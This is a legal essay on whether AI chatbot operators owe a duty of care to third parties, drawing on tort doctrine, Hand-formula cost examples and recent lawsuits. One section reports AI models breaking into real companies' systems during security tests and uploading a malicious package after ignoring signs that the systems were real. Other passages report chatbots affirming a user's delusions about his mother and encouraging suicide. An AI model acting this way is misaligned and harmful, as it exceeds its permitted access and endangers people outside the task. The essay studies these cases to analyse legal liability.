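American plaintiffs have already tried to hold website operators responsible for dangers the operators knew about. In *Doe v. Internet Brands*, an aspiring model with a profile on the networking site Model Mayhem alleged that two men found her through the site, lured her to Florida in 2011 with a fake audition, drugged and raped her, and filmed the attack. They had done the same to other women, and she alleged that Internet Brands, which owned the site, had known about the men since 2010 and warned nobody.

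In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a woman's failure-to-warn claim against a website operator, because the company could have posted a warning without removing or editing users' posts. The court expressly declined to decide whether California law imposed a duty to warn, though plaintiffs often cite the case as if it established one. Later rulings have gone against plaintiffs on that question. In *Beckman v. Match.com*, a woman sued the dating site after a man she met there stabbed her. The federal courts reconsidered her case in light of *Internet Brands* and still dismissed it, because she had no special relationship with the site.

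The Ninth Circuit went further in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). A man died after taking fentanyl bought from a dealer he met on a social network, which had recommended groups to him and emailed him when someone replied to his post. The court held that these features, which treated all content alike, did not create a duty, because no website could function if they did. This reasoning protects services that put people in touch with each other. It gives much less protection to a chatbot that explains how to load a particular gun, because the operator's own system writes the explanation.

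Beckman and the model had each used the service they sued. Using Match.com was not enough to give Beckman a special relationship with it, so someone who has never used a service will rarely have one with its operator and has to look for another exception.

### Undertaking, entrustment and the stalker's account

Someone who chooses to help can become liable for helping carelessly, which lawyers call *negligent undertaking*. The US Supreme Court applied this principle in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third party who suffers physical harm can recover if the carelessness increased the risk, if somebody relied on the help, or if the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else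 owed to the victim.

OpenAI's public descriptions of how it refers threats to the police only loosely resemble an undertaking, because they describe a company's policy rather than promise to protect a particular town, and the people of Tumbler Ridge do not seem to have relied on them. A reply to someone who has asked for help is closer to an undertaking.

*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed by Edelson PC, describes a woman's stalker as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed he had cured sleep apnea. According to the complaint, after she ended their relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. He sent the reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

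On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised. He then emailed its safety team a link to one of the reports, which used her full name. On 13 November she wrote to OpenAI, gave his name and email address, and asked it to ban him permanently. A support employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She heard nothing more. Late in December he used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and sent it to her and her family. In January police arrested him on charges that included bomb threats.

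Her lawyers say that OpenAI promised "appropriate action", but in the sentences they quote from its reply, OpenAI commits only to a careful review. To base an undertaking claim on that reply, she would have to show that she relied on it, perhaps by putting off a visit to the police, or that it left her in more danger than no reply would have. Cecilia Barnes had a firmer promise in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), where a Yahoo executive promised to personally see to the removal of fake profiles that Barnes's ex-boyfriend had posted. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligent undertaking claim but allowed her to argue that the promise itself was binding.

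Doe's lawyers argue *negligent entrustment* first. Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second), a person who supplies a thing to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously is liable for the physical harm that results. The usual example is lending a car to someone who is drunk. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court applied the rule to a shop whose clerk had sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to fill in the federal form for him. The man then shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed.

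This rule fits the restored account quite well. OpenAI cut off a man it had flagged as dangerous, then restored his access. It could still cut him off again, whereas a gun shop loses control of the gun when the customer leaves. A court would first have to extend the rule from physical things to an online service, but that seems a modest step because the rule is based on what the supplier knows about the person.

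What OpenAI knew in August is harder to establish. A flag for weapons does not show that a man is stalking his former girlfriend. Doe's lawyers say that his account contained conversations entitled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when an employee reviewed it, but they know the titles from a screenshot that he sent her about four weeks after the account was restored. She had not seen his chat logs when she sued. The titles are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI would have found if it had checked the account after her November email, and the claim that it should have cut him off then is stronger than the claim about August.

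Another difficulty is that she suffered emotional distress without physical injury. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* expresses doubt about most of her claims for that reason. It suggests that she might do better with a libel claim, which she did not bring, since ChatGPT allegedly wrote false and damaging statements about an identifiable person.

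The court order she won in April 2026 did not decide any of this. Her lawyers explained in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026) that she needed to show only a reasonable probability of success, and that the more harm she faced, the less she had to show. OpenAI had already agreed to suspend the man's account. She also wanted it to tell her if he tried to return, and to warn the police and anyone else he had threatened. According to Bloomberg Law, the judge locked the account only until 6 May, when he would consider a longer order. OpenAI said it acted on the day it was first informed, 8 April. That is hard to reconcile with her email of the previous November, unless OpenAI meant that it had only just learned of his release from custody.

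To establish a duty of care, she relied in her application on the California case in which a highway patrol officer stopped a driver on the centre median, rather than on *Tarasoff*. She argued that the way OpenAI designed and ran ChatGPT had exposed her to danger from someone else. If a court accepts that ChatGPT produced the material he used against her, she will not need to show a special relationship.

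### Risks that leave the property

Occupiers of land have long owed duties to people outside it. Under section 54 of the Restatement (Third), an occupier must take reasonable care over artificial conditions and conduct on its land that threaten physical harm to people or property elsewhere. If rocks thrown from a quarry hit a driver on a nearby road, for example, the operator cannot use the fact that the driver never visited the quarry as a defense.

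A person can also carry a hazard to others. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), workers had carried asbestos fibres home on their clothes, and relatives who had never been to the workplace later developed cancer. The California Supreme Court held that employers and property owners owed a duty to members of a worker's household. To keep the number of possible plaintiffs manageable, it did not extend the duty to friends and fellow passengers, who might also have breathed the fibres.

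The suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams resembles *Kesner*. Adams, 83, lived in Connecticut with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in August 2025. She had never used ChatGPT. Her estate alleges that the chatbot agreed with his delusions for months, including his belief that she was part of a conspiracy against him and had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. On the estate's account, the danger came from what the operator's system told a member of her household, and she was among the people most obviously at risk.

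The mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and her son's estate sued in federal court over the same murder-suicide. OpenAI called the federal suit largely a copy of the state one, according to Kang (2026), in *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*, but a judge allowed it to continue in April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge, Richard Seeborg, also rejected the company's accusation of forum shopping, which means picking a court for tactical advantage. Both suits rely on the same conversations, but OpenAI has fewer defenses against the mother's estate because she accepted no terms of service and typed nothing that a jury could hold against her. If a court treats the chatbot's replies as the operator's own conduct, a person who never used the service may have a stronger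 claim than a user.

Premises law also covers other people's conduct. Under section 318 of the Restatement (Second), someone who lets others use his land or belongings must take reasonable care to control their conduct if he is present, knows he can, and should realise he needs to. For example, a farmer who sees a guest shooting from his field across a public road must take reasonable care to stop him. An operator is present in a sense that few landlords are, because its computers carry out every request. The rule would fit the threat that Doe's stalker had ChatGPT encode. It does not cover what a user does himself after closing the app.

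### Lior's proposal

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that *Tarasoff* should extend to AI companies. A company would have to protect or warn people once it determined that a user posed a serious danger of violence, and possibly when the user was a danger to himself. Therapists owe this duty even though confidentiality is central to their work. AI companies have much weaker confidentiality obligations, so she thinks the duty would burden them less. It would also spare plaintiffs from having to explain why a model produced a given answer, since a jury could focus on how the staff responded to warnings.

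One of Lior's examples is a suit that a father brought against Google in March 2026. He alleges that its chatbot, Gemini, encouraged his son, Jonathan Gavalas, to take his own life. Google's systems had flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior suggests that adults might name an emergency contact for the company to call in such cases. However, Gavalas was a user, so his father can rely on Google's dealings with him, and the case is of little help in deciding what operators owe strangers.

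Lior raises several problems with her own proposal. Trained therapists predict violence badly, and there is no reason to think content reviewers would do better, so with so many users there would be many false alarms. Often nobody would know whom to warn. A broad duty could push companies to monitor everyone, and governments might then obtain the data companies collect. She would therefore start with a narrow duty covering only conversations that classifiers have already flagged, and she expects companies to make the rest inaccessible to staff.

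Lior's argument from confidentiality is weaker than it looks. A therapist's duties to keep a patient's secrets and to protect strangers both come from accepting responsibility for the patient. Weak confidentiality makes it easier for a company to warn someone, but it also suggests that the company has accepted less responsibility for its user. In California, under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the ease of warning cannot make up for the lack of a special relationship. Lior has shown that a duty would be workable if courts recognised one, and a legislature could create it.

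Some evidence suggests that even the original duty did harm. In *Tarasoff*, Justice Clark warned in dissent that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more people would die as a result. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 study and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5 per cent. This is only one study of a rare event, and using a chatbot is not the same as being in treatment. But a user who expects a chatbot to report him can switch to a model running on his own computer, with no classifier and no operator to suggest a helpline.

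Lior also worries that companies would avoid monitoring so as not to learn anything that triggers a duty, though she thinks courts would probably refuse to reward wilful blindness. That is probably true when the person at risk is a user, since an occupier must look for dangers to its visitors. It is less certain when the person at risk is a stranger, because a company with no relationship to the dangerous person has no duty to look for him, and running classifiers may arguably give it a duty it would not otherwise have. A narrow duty based on flags would strengthen the incentive not to monitor unless something else required the flags. Companies have other reasons to keep their classifiers, including the care they owe to suicidal users and the wish to keep criminals off the service, but a small host of open-weight models may care less about either.

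### When the model does the harm itself

In the suits so far, a person committed the violence, but in 2026 several developers disclosed incidents in which their models did the damage directly. Anthropic described four between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

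The companies whose systems the models entered do not need *Tarasoff* or any other exception, because there was no dangerous third person for the developer to control. The developer was running its own model on its own computers, so the tests were its own activity, and their risks extended beyond its property. Proving carelessness would also be easier than in most AI cases, because a plaintiff could point to the faulty connection without having to explain why the model behaved as it did. Anybody who tests a program's ability to break into networks should expect it to break into whatever it can reach, just as a shooting range should expect bullets to pass through a gap in its wall.

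The developer could reply that it meant no harm and had told the model the exercise was simulated. That would be a good defense to a charge under computer-crime laws, which generally require intent, but a negligence claim does not require it.

The victims' main difficulty is that Section 54 covers physical harm to people and property, whereas most losses from a break-in are staff time and lost business. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied recovery to businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove thousands of residents out of the area. The leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. A company whose files a model had deleted could claim property damage, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The accounting firm in the reseller case faces the same difficulty.

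English law has a stricter rule for dangerous things that escape, but it would give little help to people harmed by an AI service they never used. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held him liable although he had not been careless himself. English judges have since confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous uses of land and to damage to other people's interests in land. A model that gets out of a test and into a distant company's network has escaped, but the rule is unlikely to cover the damage because a network is not land.

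### The banned user and the stranger

Under *Tarasoff*, the stranger in the banned-user case would probably lose. The reviewer was not her attacker's therapist, and if his violent messages named nobody, she is in the same position as the child in *Thompson*. If he attacked a former wife whose name and address appeared in those messages, she would have a much better claim, but she would still have to persuade the court that an operator can have the kind of relationship with a user that creates a duty to protect others.

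An undertaking would be harder to establish. Closing the account did not make him more dangerous, and the stranger had never heard of it. The result might be different if his sister had reported him and the operator had told her, wrongly, that it had informed the police, because she might then not have called them herself. Section 324A covers this situation, since the person who relies on the help does not have to be the person who gets hurt.

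Entrustment depends on what the operator knew about the user's second account, since it had already cut off his first. Section 390 applies if the supplier has "reason to know" of the danger, which the Restatement defines as having the relevant facts, with no duty to look for them. If the operator's system had matched his phone at sign-up and let him in anyway, the plaintiff could argue that the operator knowingly gave him the service back. If the operator had no system to compare phones, it could argue that it never had the relevant fact, even though two of its own records contained the phone's details.

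Her best claim would come from the conversations in the second account. If the model had helped him choose the place or encouraged him to act, she could base her claim on the operator's own activity and use the earlier ban as evidence of what the operator knew.

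## What counts as a reasonable precaution

An operator that owes someone a duty of care must take reasonable precautions, not every precaution that might have kept that person safe. In the banned-user case, the stranger's lawyers could argue that the operator should have compared new phones with banned ones, paid people to read the man's later messages, or called the police. Each of these costs money and some intrude on other users, so a court has to decide which of them a reasonable operator would have taken.

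### The Hand formula

The best-known test for whether a precaution was reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the barge, the *Anna C*, was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines, the lines gave way, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but it sank.

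The judges had to decide whether her owner had been careless to leave her unattended. Judge Learned Hand made the answer depend on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

An attendant is more useful in a storm or a crowded harbour, but Hand added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in a busy wartime harbour. He left open whether the same was true at night, when custom might decide the question. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

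Economists later built a general theory of accidents on this passage. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's test differs somewhat from the economists' version, which weighs the cost of each extra precaution against the extra harm it would prevent. The economists' version suits software better because no classifier removes a risk entirely. If reading flagged messages would prevent one attack in twenty, the operator should compare the cost of reading them with a twentieth of the expected harm.

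Jurors are seldom told to weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability of harm. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction mentions neither cost nor probability. A company that shows jurors its calculations also takes a risk. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing that the company had put off inexpensive changes to the Pinto's fuel tank, though the judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

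English judges have sometimes refused to count the burden of precautions at all. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. The club won because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. But Lord Reid said that judges should ignore the difficulty of prevention, and that cricket should not be played at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk.

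Ramakrishnan uses this remark to answer Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangerous behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution was available. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In every suit he found over a model's dangerous behaviour, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to prevent.

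### Costlier security needs stronger evidence

California judges apply much the same balancing test in cases about crimes on premises. They use it to decide how far the duty extends, so a jury may never consider whether an expensive precaution was reasonable.

The leading example is the California Supreme Court's *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993). Ann M. was working alone in a photo shop in San Diego when a man walked in like a customer, raped her at knifepoint and robbed the shop. Tenants had complained about people loitering in the shopping centre, and she said they had asked its owner for walking patrols. They instead got a security company that drove past three or four times a day. The court held that the owner had no duty to hire guards, and it considered burdens beyond the guards' wages. It reasoned that nobody knows how many guards are enough to deter crime, so a landlord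 could not tell when he had met the duty, and that requiring businesses to hire private police forces also burdens society.

An operator could make much the same argument about human reviewers, and the California Supreme Court's decision in *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005) would further support it. *Delgado* sorts the measures in earlier cases into burdensome and simple ones. A business usually has a duty to take burdensome measures, such as hiring guards, installing bright lighting or stronger fences, or monitoring security cameras, only when there is evidence of similar earlier crimes. Simple steps don't require that evidence. In *Delgado*, the bouncer who expected a fight could have tried to talk the aggressive group out of following the customer outside, or checked that the guard in the car park was at his post.

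Reading flagged messages is like watching security camera footage that a classifier has already narrowed to the parts that look dangerous. The amount of work left depends mostly on how often the classifier is wrong.

Courts also consider the harm a precaution would do to innocent people. In *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), a 17-year-old bystander sued the owner of a mobile-home park after being shot during a gang confrontation there. He argued that the owner should never have rented to gang members. His grandmother testified that when the manager raised the matter, the owner answered, "Their money is as good as yours." The California Supreme Court still refused to make landlords turn away people they suspect of belonging to gangs. It reasoned that landlords would reject applicants because of their ethnicity, their clothes or their teenage sons, and that checking criminal records would be expensive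 and unreliable. A landlord might have to evict an existing tenant, but only if violence involving that tenant was highly foreseeable.

The *Castaneda* judges started with the specific measure the plaintiff said was missing, estimated its financial and social cost, and weighed that cost against the likelihood of the harm it would have prevented. Under this approach, an operator would rarely have to refuse accounts to people who merely resemble dangerous users, but the case for closing the account of someone who has made threats is much stronger.

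### A worked example

The same comparison can be made with numbers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Every other figure in this example is assumed.

Suppose an operator has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in ten million is about to commit serious violence. A classifier catches 90 per cent of these 120 people, or 108, and wrongly flags a small share of everyone else. Human review costs $10 per flag and prevents only 5 per cent of the harms caught, because reviewers misjudge some cases and the police can do nothing about others. Each harm costs $10 million, somewhat less than the figure American regulators use for a single death. Review therefore prevents 5.4 harms a week, which saves $54 million. Whether it is worth paying for depends on the share of harmless users the classifier flags.

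| | 0.01% of harmless users flagged | 1% of harmless users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly flagged | 120,000 | 12 million |
| Flags for each real threat | about 1,100 | about 111,000 |
| Cost of review | $1.2 million | $120 million |
| Harm averted | $54 million | $54 million |

At the lower false-flag rate, review would be worth 45 times its cost, so an operator that skipped it would look careless. Review would be worth paying for even if it prevented only one in 900 of the harms caught. At the higher rate, review costs more than twice what it saves, so the operator could reasonably leave it out. Costs and savings are equal at a false-flag rate of 0.45 per cent. Outsiders cannot easily estimate how often an operator's classifier is wrong, so a plaintiff's lawyers would want the operator's records of its error rate.

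Reviewing is dull and difficult even with the good classifier. If each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer would see a real threat about once a month and might well miss it. With the bad classifier, a reviewer would see one about every nine years.

A second, independent signal with the same error rates would raise the chance that a flagged user is dangerous from one in 1,100 to about eight in nine. Independent signals are rare. For example, a crime novelist who sets off the classifier on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday. A complaint from a relative is closer to independent. In the banned-user case, the man was banned after a person read his messages, so matching his phone at sign-up would add evidence that another classifier flag would not.

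The example has so far left out the loss of privacy for the 120,000 people wrongly flagged each week, whose conversations a stranger would read. If that loss were worth $100 per person, it would add $12 million a week to the cost of review, and review would still pass. It would fail if the loss were more than about $440 per person. The loss is hard to price, since someone who had described an assault or an illness might value it far higher.

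Reporting people to the police can do much more damage than reading their messages. Lior, in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, warns of the consequences for people when a company suspends their accounts or gives their information to the authorities because someone misread a signal. If reviewers wrongly reported one per cent of the harmless people flagged, the police would receive 1,200 mistaken reports a week and at most 108 correct ones. Reading a flag and reporting a user should therefore count as separate precautions, and an operator could be careless for failing to read a flag without being careless for failing to report the user.

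### Users in distress

Signs of mental distress are far more common than plans for violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.15 per cent for suicidal planning. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) does not update either rate. If both rates still held for 1.2 billion users, they would amount to 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week, respectively. These rates are 7,000 and 15,000 times the rate assumed for imminent violence.

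With numbers like these, false alarms are no longer the main problem. If a self-harm classifier had the same assumed error rates as the good one above, about 93 per cent of its flags would be correct. Reviewing them all would cost about $17 million a week, which the Hand formula would justify if review prevented two deaths a week. But a correct flag shows only that someone is talking about suicide, and most of those people will not attempt it that week. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in how it measures rare conversations have a large effect on them.

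Reviewing every flag at ten minutes each would take more than 7,000 full-time staff, a burden that an operator could fairly compare to hiring guards. The operator could start by reviewing people the classifier has flagged repeatedly. The girl in the underage case, who had eleven flags, would be among the first reviewed.

Changing how the model replies is cheaper still, since it protects every user at once without anyone having to read anything. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 as complying with the desired behaviour 92 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the version released about ten weeks earlier. On self-harm, the score rose from 77 to 91 per cent. Although the company ran these tests itself, they are good evidence that improvement was possible at a bearable cost. A person harmed before the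 update might not be able to use them to prove carelessness, because American courts generally exclude evidence of later improvements for that purpose, though they can admit it if the company denies that the improvement was feasible.

The operator could argue that good behaviour is hard to define here, since the clinicians who rated the replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This helps an operator defend a borderline reply, but not one that agrees with a teenager's reasons for hurting herself.

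The OpenAI post of May 2026 describes another automatic precaution, in which a model writes short notes about earlier warning signs and ChatGPT consults them for a limited time if a later conversation looks dangerous. In the company's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52 per cent where the danger was to other people and by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm. Testers showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes, so the burden on other users seems small. An operator without a similar system would now find it harder to argue that connecting a user's scattered messages is impractical, though the notes are a sensitive record.

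### Proving that the precaution would have helped

A plaintiff who proves that the operator should have taken a precaution still has to show that it would have prevented her injury. In the California Supreme Court's *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), three men beat a courier and tried to rape her while she delivered a package to a 300-unit apartment complex near Los Angeles. In the previous year, the owners had received 41 reports of trespassers and 45 of broken gates or fences. A gang reportedly had its headquarters there, and guards walked the manager to her car at her request.

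The court assumed that the owners had been careless in not providing daytime guards and working gates, but still ruled against the courier, four votes to three. Nobody had caught her attackers, and they might have been tenants with keys, whom a locked gate would not have kept out. She had to show it was "more probable than not" that better security would have prevented the attack, and the court dismissed as speculation a security expert's opinion that it would have.

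Plaintiffs suing an operator usually know who hurt them, and the logs may show exactly how he used the service, but they may still struggle to prove that the operator's failure to review that use caused the harm. In the worked example, review is worth 45 times its cost but prevents only 5 per cent of the harms caught, so a victim of one of those attacks would have to admit that it would probably have happened anyway. If every victim were in the same position, the operator could skip a plainly worthwhile precaution and never pay damages.

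Evidence about the particular attack can overcome this. Review would have been much more likely to help if the man had named his victim and the date, or if a reviewer had already wanted to call the police. The type of precaution also matters. The California Supreme Court endorsed a distinction between injuries that a lock or fence would have prevented and injuries in an open area that only a "Berlin Wall" could protect. Blocking a banned man's phone seems similar to a lock, but he could borrow another phone or open an account with a different company.

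An operator can argue that refusing a user would not have prevented the harm, because he could have switched to another company's model or run one on his own computer. This argument is weak if the operator's model gave the harmful help. A gun shop that sells a rifle to a drunk man does not normally escape liability because he could have gone to another shop, and a careful competitor would also have refused him. The argument is stronger if the only complaint is that the operator let someone keep an account, because the plaintiff then has to say what the user would have done without it.

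People also do not always look for a substitute. When Britain replaced poisonous household gas with natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third, because many people did not turn to another method. A distressed girl who has confided in one chatbot for four months may not start again with another. The man who broke into the accounting firm's network in the reseller case had a definite aim, so he probably would have tried another model.

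### Weil's objection and Ramakrishnan's reply

Weil thinks the rules on causation will defeat many suits against developers. If a developer skipped some tests and its model then gave dangerous advice, the plaintiff must show that those tests would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. This is difficult when nobody can trace why the model gave the advice. The Raine family, for example, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement. If they prove this, they will still have to show that the shortened evaluation led to what ChatGPT told their son.

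Ramakrishnan answers that judges have often required less proof when the usual requirement would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. For instance, many courts presume that an injured person would have heeded a warning the company never gave. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

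This would help the man in the medicine case a great deal, since liver failure is the reason his painkiller has a daily limit. Ramakrishnan's answer is less convincing, at least in California, when the complaint is about a failure to stop a criminal. The lower court in *Saelzler* had made the owners prove that better security would not have helped. The California Supreme Court reversed and said that even a flagrant failure to provide security would not justify shifting the burden of proof.

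Ramakrishnan relies on an older decision of the same court, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. The court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have said what happened. An operator that deleted conversations it should have kept might bear the same burden of proof, which would matter more to plaintiffs than any general relaxation of the rules.

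### When testing creates evidence

Liability may also discourage companies from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan explains that a test that finds a fault can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk, and that a jury may award punitive damages if it believes the company knew. Makers of cars and chemicals face similar incentives, but regulators can order them to test their products or report hazards. AI developers have no equivalent regulator. State laws in California and New York require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic harm, but those protocols would not cover a chatbot's mistakes about painkillers.

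The rules on causation can even favour a riskier way of releasing a model. If a criminal uses a model through an API, the operator's logs may show what he did, but if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, his victims may never find out which model he used. Strict liability would not correct this, because the victims would still have to identify the model. Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a jury may find the open release itself careless.

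There is some evidence that companies will publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI released its estimates of suicidal and psychotic users two months after the Raine family sued, even though those figures help plaintiffs show that harm was foreseeable. In *Delgado*, the California Supreme Court held that a business does not take on a general duty to protect its customers merely by hiring a guard. Running a classifier should not create such a duty either, although a company whose staff read the flags has to be ready to respond to them.

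The incentive to take precautions is weakest when the possible harm is larger than the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A $10 million safety programme would cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a $50 million programme to 0.5 per cent, and a $200 million programme to 0.1 per cent. The most expensive programme easily passes the Hand formula, because choosing it over the middle one costs an extra $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm.

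The developer, however, can lose only its $5 billion. Under strict liability its cheapest choice is the $10 million programme, which has an average cost of $60 million once the 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy is included. The $50 million programme would cost it $75 million on average, and the $200 million programme $205 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a careful company may escape liability altogether. On his figures, that depends on which programme courts accept as reasonable care. If they accepted the $50 million programme, the developer would buy it to avoid the $60 million average cost of the cheapest one. If they insisted on the $200 million programme, a developer that cared only about money would buy the cheapest one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that the government or independent experts should check developers'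 precautions before any harm occurs.

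## Open and obvious dangers, warnings and disclaimers

The operator in the medicine case took one very cheap precaution, a line under the text box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. The operator's lawyers would argue that, because of this warning, the man with the bad back knew the risk of relying on the chatbot. Occupiers have long made the same argument about ice, steep stairs and deep water. Lawyers call a danger *open and obvious* if a reasonable visitor would notice and understand it without a warning, and in some states an occupier does not have to protect visitors from such a danger.

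### Section 343A and its exceptions

Under section 343A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an occupier is not liable to an invitee for a danger that is obvious or that the invitee knows about, unless the occupier should expect it to harm the invitee anyway. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) treats a danger as obvious if an average person of ordinary intelligence would probably discover it on casual inspection. The Restatement's commentary counts a danger as known only if the invitee also appreciates how likely and how serious the harm is.

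An occupier should still expect an obvious danger to cause harm if visitors are likely to be distracted, as shoppers are by a display, or to forget the danger after noticing it. The occupier should also expect harm if a reasonable person would face the danger because the alternative is worse, as a tenant does when an icy step is the only way out of her building.

These exceptions apply quite well to chatbots. A user absorbed in a long conversation will probably stop noticing a disclaimer he has seen several hundred times. Someone in pain who has no doctor to call may reasonably ask a chatbot even though he knows it is sometimes wrong.

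### From a complete bar to one factor

Under the older rule, a visitor injured by an obvious danger could recover nothing (Claims Journal, *Court Rules Open and Obvious Defense Not a Complete Bar to Recovery*, 2013). West Virginia's highest court abolished that rule in *Hersh v. E-T Enterprises* (2013), in which a man had fallen on outdoor steps after the owners removed the handrails. Under the new rule, quoted by the law firm Manchin Injury Law, a visitor's decision to face an obvious hazard is "merely an element" for the jury to consider in dividing the blame. Chief Justice Benjamin, dissenting in *Walter E. and Mary L. Hersh v. E-T Enterprises, et al* (2013), complained that the majority had confused the state's negligence law by overruling a doctrine dating to 1902.

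The legislature agreed with the dissent and in 2015 passed a bill to reinstate the doctrine permanently, according to LegiScan's *WV SB13* (2015). Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Limiting civil liability of a possessor of real property*, an occupier owes no duty to protect people from dangers that are obvious or "as well known to the person injured as they are to the owner". The statute covers only real property, so a chatbot operator could not rely on it directly. Even if it applied, comparing what each side knew would often favour the user, since an operator has test results, complaints and error rates that its users never see.

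Michigan adopted the same position as *Hersh* ten years later and has kept it. The state's Supreme Court decided two cases together, *Kandil-Elsayed v. F & E Oil* and *Pinsky v. Kroger Co. of Michigan* (2023). Ahlam Kandil-Elsayed had slipped on snow while walking from a petrol pump to pay, and Renee Pinsky had tripped over a cable that ran from a supermarket checkout to a display basket. Under a 2001 precedent, an occupier had no duty to protect visitors from an obvious danger unless the danger had "special aspects", such as standing water across the only exit or an unguarded 30-foot pit in a car park.

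The court overruled that precedent and sent both cases back. Michigan occupiers now owe invitees reasonable care whether or not a danger is obvious. Juries consider obviousness when deciding whether the occupier was careless and how far to reduce damages for the visitor's own carelessness. Justice Viviano argued in dissent that owners cannot foresee the rare injury from an obvious hazard because people normally see and avoid it. He also objected that owners would now have to clear every patch of visible snow at once. These objections are reasonable for snow but weaker for hazards that visitors cannot see.

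This change would matter most at the start of a case. In a state that still treats obviousness as part of duty, an operator could ask a judge to dismiss the medicine case by arguing that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. In Michigan, it would have to make that argument to a jury.

### Swimming in a lake and sitting at a window

English judges give more weight to an adult's free choice. In *Tomlinson v. Congleton Borough Council* (2003), an 18-year-old ignored notices that forbade swimming in a lake, dived into shallow water and broke his neck. The House of Lords rejected his claim. Lord Hoffmann thought that people who want to climb mountains or swim in lakes may do so at their own risk, and that it would be unjust to destroy beaches that families used harmlessly to protect people who ignored a perfectly obvious danger. *Extracts from the House of Lords Judgement*, on a river-swimming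 website, records that the trial judge also saw no point in a warning, since a swimmer would have learned nothing new from it.

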